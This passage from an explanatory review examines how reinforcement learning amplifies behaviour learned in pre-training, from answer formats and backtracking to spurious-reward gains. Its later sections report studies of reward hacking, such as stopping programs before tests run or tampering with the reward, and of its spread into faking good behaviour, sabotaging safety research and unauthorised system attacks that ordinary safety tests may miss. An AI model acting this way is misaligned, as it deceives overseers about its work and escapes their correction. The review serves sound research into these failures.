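Bansal and colleagues saw both patterns in the same 1-billion-parameter model, depending on whether SFT came before RL. On GSM8K, SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32, and RL afterwards raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Applying RL directly to the same pre-training checkpoint raised both measures substantially. The researchers suggest that after SFT on solutions to the same questions, the model mainly refines what it has seen, whereas without SFT it has to find its own solutions.

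Their data also fit a less dramatic explanation. From 10 billion pre-training tokens onwards, RL alone reached about the same pass@32 as SFT followed by RL, but in the second case SFT had provided most of that coverage before RL began. So whether RL seems to sharpen existing abilities or add new ones depends partly on where the comparison starts.

SFT can't be the general cause of sharpening, because Yue and colleagues also found sharpening in base models that went straight to RL. Those models started with much better coverage. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH-500 problems in 256 attempts, so RL could raise that figure by at most 3.8 points. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at k = 32, while many of the base models Yue and colleagues tested overtook their RL-trained versions only at larger k.

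Yuan and colleagues argue that the conclusion that RL only reorders existing answers holds for tasks that the base model already does well given many attempts. Evidence from weaker starting points supports this view. For example, Zhang, Neubig and Yue found large pass@128 gains on synthetic arithmetic problems just beyond what the base model could solve, and Sun and colleagues found their largest gain where the model had never succeeded.

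Outside information can widen coverage even when ordinary RL doesn't. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k they plotted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2026)* combines a teacher's guidance with RL. The method samples many answers to find questions at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model guidance on those questions, and then applies RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The teacher supplied the new ways of reasoning and RL made them reliable, so the result doesn't show that RL alone would have found them.

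Together, the experiments rule out the strongest form of the sharpening view. RL can teach procedures that work on new questions and that the starting model failed to produce in hundreds or thousands of attempts. These gains are most common when the model already has the component skills and some intermediate success earns a reward. On standard mathematics benchmarks with strong base models, RL mostly improves reliability, often with some loss of coverage.

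### What new mathematical proofs add

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written those solutions down, so the models can't have been repeating them from pre-training data. This shows that systems built on language models can produce new results.

A new proof from a model trained with RL doesn't show how much RL contributed. Pre-training supplied the mathematical knowledge, RL made long reasoning more reliable, and some systems also made many attempts or used software to check proofs. The proof may combine familiar steps in an order that the base model would have produced once in a billion attempts, or it may depend on a technique that the model first learned during RL, and it would look the same either way.

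## What does reinforcement learning amplify besides correct answers?

An RL update reinforces everything in a successful rollout, including its format, its tone and any habits that didn't contribute to the success. A habit becomes more common if it appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model writes half of its solutions in algebra and half as short programs. The algebra is right 30% of the time and the programs 20%, so the overall pass rate is 25%. In a large GRPO group, algebra solutions have an average advantage of (0.30 − 0.25)/0.433, or +0.12, and programs have an average of −0.12. Training therefore discourages programs on average, even though some of them are correct.

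This small difference compounds over rounds of RL. If each round keeps the correct answers and trains the model to reproduce them, as in the parity problem, the ratio of algebra to program solutions grows by a factor of 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, every round. Starting from an even split, algebra makes up 60% of solutions after one round and 98% after ten. If it had started at 1%, it would have passed 50% after 12 rounds.

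Useless habits can spread too. Suppose that 60% of the algebra solutions and 20% of the programs begin with "Okay". The word doesn't affect the answer, but the share of solutions that begin with it rises from 40% to nearly 60% as the model shifts from an even mix of the two methods to almost all algebra. The model also stops solving questions that it could solve only by writing a program, so coverage falls.

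### One format takes over

Researchers can rarely trace a habit back to pre-training, because most developers don't publish their data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pre-trained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They used mathematical text mixed with various amounts of three sets of worked problems:

| Set | Problems | Form of the solutions | Model that wrote them |
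|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language | Llama 3.1-405B |

Every TinyGSM solution uses the same function name, and the team used marks like this to tell which dataset an answer resembled. They then ran RL on GSM8K questions, mostly with PPO.

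A 150-million-parameter model pre-trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the questions, when its accuracy also rose most. By the end, pass@64 had slightly declined. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language, pass@64 held steady and pass@1 was about the same, so the model did not have to lose variety to reach that accuracy on the first attempt.

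RL doesn't always amplify the most common answer format or the most accurate one. In one model, 62% of answers initially looked like OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% like TinyGSM, but RL made TinyGSM dominant. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but RL made OpenMathInstruct1 dominant and the final accuracy was lower.

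Model size also affects which format reinforcement learning amplifies. After pre-training on all three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model switched to ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. The example with algebra and programs can't produce this result because it keeps each style's pass rate fixed. In a real run, a style that starts out less accurate can improve faster and overtake the others.

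RL also standardised details that can't affect correctness. For example, a model pre-trained only on TinyGSM settled on one kind of quotation mark around the comment that restates the question. But RL changed accuracy as well as format. After RL on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH-500 problems.

GRPO led to the same convergence, but less smoothly. In one run, the model's outputs seemed to be converging on ordinary language, then switched to the TinyGSM style. Accuracy dropped temporarily during the switch.

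### Checking and backtracking

Some habits do help, and a model that lacks them may gain little from RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown, each for 250 steps of PPO. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

The team looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. Even Llama 3.1-70B, with more than 20 times as many parameters, rarely backtracked. During RL, Qwen's answers became longer, and it checked and backtracked more as its score rose.

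To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that demonstrated them, then repeated the RL. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with the same habits but wrong answers worked just as well, so Llama hadn't simply learned how to solve the puzzles. With placeholder text of the same length instead, Llama scored only 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

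RL kept only some of the habits that fine-tuning had added. When the fine-tuning examples included all four habits, checking and backtracking became more common during RL, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common. But each of the latter two persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking. RL may have kept it because it accompanied a habit that led to success, like the "Okay" in the earlier example.

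Ordinary text can also supply these habits. The team selected web pages about mathematics that showed the habits and a control set that mostly didn't. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved with RL about as much as Qwen had. Llama improved little with RL after training on the control set, so the difference can't come from Qwen's writing style or the new format.

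This evidence is strong, but it comes from one puzzle that rewards trial and error, and other tasks may favour other habits. In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) also prepared models for RL by adding useful behaviours. In their analysis, how much an update helps depends on whether rollout accuracy is informative and on how strongly the training examples affect performance on other questions.

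Training before RL can also determine whether a model's written reasoning matches its answer. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a language model first trained to name the best chess move directly was the strongest player after RL, but its reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. A model first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well after RL, and its reasoning was consistent with its moves.

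### Gains from random rewards

If RL mainly brings out habits from pre-training, it might work even with a poor reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
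| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| The model's most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 points |
| Pure chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the chance, wrong-answer and box rewards, and some got worse.

Shao, Li and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write Python code. It did so in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the poor rewards, at least about 90% of solutions contained code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's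 score by 21.6 points.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its solutions. Those solutions were correct 39.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for solutions without code. RL improved this model mainly by making it stop writing code.

A random reward can't favour code directly, because code and ordinary language earn it equally often. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the shift towards code to GRPO's clipping. With a typical setting, clipping takes effect once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20% of its starting value. A token that starts at 90% would have to exceed 100% to reach the upper limit, so clipping never blocks its increases, but it does block decreases below 72%. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier. Without clipping, scores rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

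Other researchers argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5's pre-training data probably included questions from popular benchmarks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of the text of MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them and Llama 3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with poor rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

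Memorised answers would also explain why the gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. The poor rewards changed scores on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the team changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is hard to do from memory alone. When they changed the story around the numbers, it stopped writing code. The model may have memorised kinds of problems and ways to solve them, as well as particular answers.

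*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives another possible account of clipping, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how random the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* describes a further explanation, that bad rewards harm strong models less, and notes that some models outside the Qwen family have improved too.

Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, so the cause must lie in the checkpoints themselves, and the strength of the sampled answers can't be the whole explanation.

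A higher MATH-500 score after RL on a Qwen2.5 model doesn't prove that the model learned any mathematics from the reward. The causes of such gains remain unsettled, and many RL experiments use these models. Comparing results with those from a random reward, other model families and new questions would show how much of a gain came from the reward.

### Cheating the checker

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program stop before its tests can run. A successful cheat gets the same reward as a correct solution, so RL reinforces both.

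Suppose that a cheat always works and honest solutions pass 25% of the time. In the simple model of repeated rounds, the odds of cheating quadruple each round, and a cheat that starts as one in a million answers makes up half of all answers after ten rounds. If honest solutions pass 90% of the time, the odds grow by only 11% per round. Cheating therefore has the greatest advantage on questions that the model can't yet solve honestly. Better pre-training can reduce that advantage, but it can also make the model better at finding cheats.

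*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested how starting behaviour affects cheating. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during RL. After SFT on data that included some cheating, the models began RL with a cheating rate near zero but learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. Two of them reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Some turned to cheating when their honest performance stopped improving, and others gave up correct solutions they already had. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama 3.1-8B resisted cheating even after such SFT, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

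### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They trained a model on documents describing reward hacks, then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those hacks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and sabotage safety research. It did not need these other behaviours to earn the reward.

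Pre-training may explain why reinforcing cheating can also lead to wider misbehaviour. If text about cheating often appears alongside text about other bad behaviour, both behaviours may depend on some of the same parameters, so reinforcing one would also strengthen the other. The most reliable remedy in the Anthropic study, called inoculation prompting, fits this explanation. The researchers instructed the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, perhaps because cheating now counted as following instructions.

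Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. Misbehaviour in simulated situations rose as cheating became more common, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting again prevented most of the rise. A replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so its effect may depend on the model or the prompt's wording.

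In a larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained one of Anthropic's large models on 80 production environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked computer systems it had no permission to enter and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. When a test had no obvious grader, however, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the team found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. Ordinary safety tests could therefore easily miss the problem.

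RL that rewards bad behaviour doesn't always lead to severe misbehaviour more widely. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes RL that rewarded cheating or harmful compliance in models that had already learned to follow a written set of principles. Rates of the most extreme forms of wider misbehaviour stayed near zero, although scores on several safety tests got slightly worse.

### Can pre-training data change behaviour after RL?

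Developers could try to prevent these problems by changing the text a model learns from before RL. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about badly behaved AI made models behave worse, while text about well-behaved AI made them behave better. The effects lasted through SFT and preference tuning. They may not last through RL with verifiable rewards, which, unlike those stages, repeatedly rewards whatever passes a check.

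According to Jose and Stastny, an OpenAI study from March 2026 found that mid-training on text about good behaviour improved scores in situations close to that text, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after training for reasoning.

Jose and Stastny tested the idea on reward hacking. Before RL, they trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But it learned to cheat sooner during RL than a model trained without the documents, and it misbehaved more afterwards. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

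Another set of documents, which linked reward hacking to consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong), did have the intended effect. After RL taught the model to cheat, the model gave consequentialist answers to moral questions much more often. Neither the documents nor RL alone had this effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that a modest amount of text can create a new association more easily than it can override one from pre-training. They tested only one model, and 200 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used in pre-training, so a larger effort might still override an existing association.

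The backtracking experiment succeeded with far less text, only 8.3 million tokens. But backtracking earned rewards, so RL further strengthened the behaviour that the text had introduced. Text that discourages cheating has to remain effective even when RL rewards cheating.

### Why a low starting probability isn't enough

Making a behaviour rare before RL delays its appearance and may keep it out of a short run, but a long run gives even very rare behaviour many chances to appear. Over the 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a behaviour with a fixed probability of one in a million per rollout would have had a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once. At one in a billion, the chance would have been about 0.5%. If a rollout that cheats is the only one to succeed in a group of 16, its advantage is 3.9, so even a single appearance is strongly reinforced. The probability of cheating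 can also rise before it first appears, because updates for other answers change the same network.

A model's starting rate of cheating doesn't reliably predict how long cheating will take to become common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 RL runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and noted when at least half of the rollouts cheated. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the questions and chance. Sampling more answers per question, which helps RL find rare correct solutions, also made models reach that point sooner.

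Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that learns from a few small runs and predicts when cheating will take over in a new one. Its typical error was 11.3%. They used it to reorder the same questions, which nearly doubled how long training ran before cheating took over. Developers can also repair or remove the tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to do so, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.
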